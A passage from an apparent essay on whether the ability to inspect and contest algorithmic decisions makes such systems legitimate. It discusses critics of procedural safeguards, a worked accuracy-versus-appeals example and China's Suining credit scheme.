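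Premise 4 is too strict, because a claimant doesn't have to read the file herself. It could require that she, or someone who must act at her request, can inspect the representation and effectively challenge it. If the state pays for the representative, the revised premise answers most of the complaint about burdening the weak. It also leaves regulators to do the work they do better, such as testing a rule that affects everyone.

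A defender of collective checks can still say that a woman with a false debt in a well-regulated system has suffered a mistake rather than an illegitimate use of power. That seems right if someone corrects the error when she points it out. But if nobody has to listen to her, good regulation elsewhere does nothing to constrain the agency's power over her.

### Contestation as cover

Other critics think these rights are too weak to let the governed answer back, and may even protect systems that should not exist. Green made this criticism of human review, which can make a faulty system look safe. Waldman extends it to procedural safeguards in general, including Citron's proposals, because he expects companies to twist them to serve their own ends. He cites Lauren Edelman's research on American civil rights law, which found that compliance staff used procedures to protect employers instead of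 making workplaces more equal.

Waldman wants society to set substantive standards that every system must meet, have independent people test the code, and refuse to deploy systems that fail. San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition is an example of refusing a technology altogether.

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that legitimacy depends on whether the governed authorised the power through institutions that represent them. They object that people's rights currently take effect only after harm has occurred. Under their proposal, a tenants' council or a tribal government could refuse a tool before anyone used it on its members.

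Lazar gives the example of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. He considers its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it exists only by the company's decision.

Some choices also cannot be appealed. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A claimant who would have done better under one of those policies has no decision to challenge, because the agency never adopted the policy.

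All of this is consistent with the argument's conclusion that inspection and challenge are necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. It does count against an organisation that offers its appeals process as proof that it has the right to run the system. Companies have a motive to do this, since hearing appeals usually costs less than giving up a profitable system.

But legal challenges have also helped to end bad systems or stop their worst uses, as with Idaho's care budgets, the dismissal of Houston's teachers over secret scores, and Robodebt. In each case people challenged the method as well as their own records. Contestation seems more likely to serve as cover when a company lets people dispute an entry in a file but not how it uses that entry. Waldman's remedy has a similar weakness, because a company that can twist an appeals process can also hire a friendly auditor. He therefore insists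 that auditors be independent, and reviewers of individual decisions need to be independent too.

### An accurate system that explains nothing

Suppose an agency decides a million benefit claims a year. Its staff get 97 per cent of them right, and appeals correct half the mistakes. A new system gets 99.9 per cent right but gives no reasons and allows no appeals.

| | Staff, with appeals | New system, without appeals |
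|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 15,000 | 0 |
| Left wrong | 15,000 | 1,000 |

A claimant who cared only about getting the right decision would choose the new system. But the system lacks legitimacy according to the argument, and someone who judges systems by results will think this shows the argument is wrong.

The agency's third option is to keep the new system and let people appeal. If appeals again corrected half of the mistakes, 500 would remain. Lazar's argument about emergencies applies here: good ends can't justify ignoring people's objections to unaccountable power if the powerful could resolve those objections at reasonable cost. The system's accuracy is a reason to use it, but it doesn't justify refusing to hear the 1,000 people it gets wrong. The agency could resolve their objections without explaining the model, by showing each claimant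 the records it used, accepting evidence that the records are wrong, and deciding again.

The choice is harder when openness would make decisions less accurate, for example by showing fraudsters which signals to avoid. Danaher's example of tax enforcement suggests that secrecy is tolerable when people can answer at the stage that could really harm them. Software might select tax returns for audit without explanation. A woman whose return is selected must undergo an inspection, but she can produce her receipts before she owes anything. Vredenburgh similarly would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, if people have no chance to learn how to comply, but she allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits.

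The 99.9 per cent figure also depends on how the agency judges its decisions. If it counts a decision as right whenever the decision fits its records, then a refusal based on another woman's income counts as right, and without appeals the agency is less likely to discover the mistake.

### Suining: a fair hearing under an unjust rule

The opposite case is a system that people can challenge in every detail but that pursues an unjust aim. Suining, a county in the eastern Chinese province of Jiangsu, provides the aim. In 2010 it started a "mass credit" scheme that gave residents 1,000 points and changed the total according to their conduct. The China scholar Rogier Creemers and press reports give values that include these:

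| Conduct | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Winning a national honour | +100 |
| Having a child without family planning permission | −35 |
| Drunk driving | −50 |
| Causing a disturbance that blocks a party or government office | −50 |
| Using the internet to accuse others falsely | −100 |

The county graded residents from A to D. Those with an A had better access to jobs, while those with low grades faced closer scrutiny in matters such as welfare and business licences. Residents could regain lost points after two to five years.

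If Suining had also let residents see their files, given them free advocates and provided an independent reviewer, a man whose file contained a namesake's drunk-driving conviction would have got his 50 points back. A woman who had a child without permission would have lost her appeal, because the record was true, the rule was public and the county had subtracted the correct number of points. All her rights would have worked as intended, and she would still have had a lower score for having a baby. If she had joined a protest that blocked the county offices, she could have lost another 50 points.

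This imaginary Suining satisfies the argument's condition, so the case against it must rest on other grounds. Lazar asks what a power is for, who has the right to hold it, and how they exercise it. Good appeals address only the last question. In Pettit's terms, Suining would have contestation without the electoral half of democracy, since residents had no free election in which to reject the scheme.

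One could try to repair the argument by requiring that people be able to challenge the rule itself. The mother could then object that a county has no right to deduct points for births. But the reviewer would need some standard for judging her objection. Chinese law at the time restricted how many children people could have, so a reviewer who applied it faithfully would probably have ruled against her.

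Public criticism had more effect on the real scheme. One Chinese newspaper compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation, and the county later dropped the A-to-D grades.

China's national social credit system, for which the government published a plan in 2014, mainly collects records of whether companies and individuals comply with the law, and much of it concerns companies. It doesn't give every citizen a single score, although Suining's scheme is often mistaken for a small version of one that does. Some other places, such as the city of Rongcheng, have also run their own points schemes.

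The national system affects individuals most directly through blacklists. The best known is the courts' list of people who have failed to obey a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt, although the court believes they are able to. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Someone listed by mistake can ask the court to remove her, and those who pay can come off the list.

Enforcing court judgments is a much easier aim to defend than discouraging unauthorised births. But a debtor may accept that she belongs on the list and still think it wrong to stop her taking a train to see her family. She is then in much the same position as the mother in Suining. The court can correct the list, but that doesn't address her objection to the penalty.
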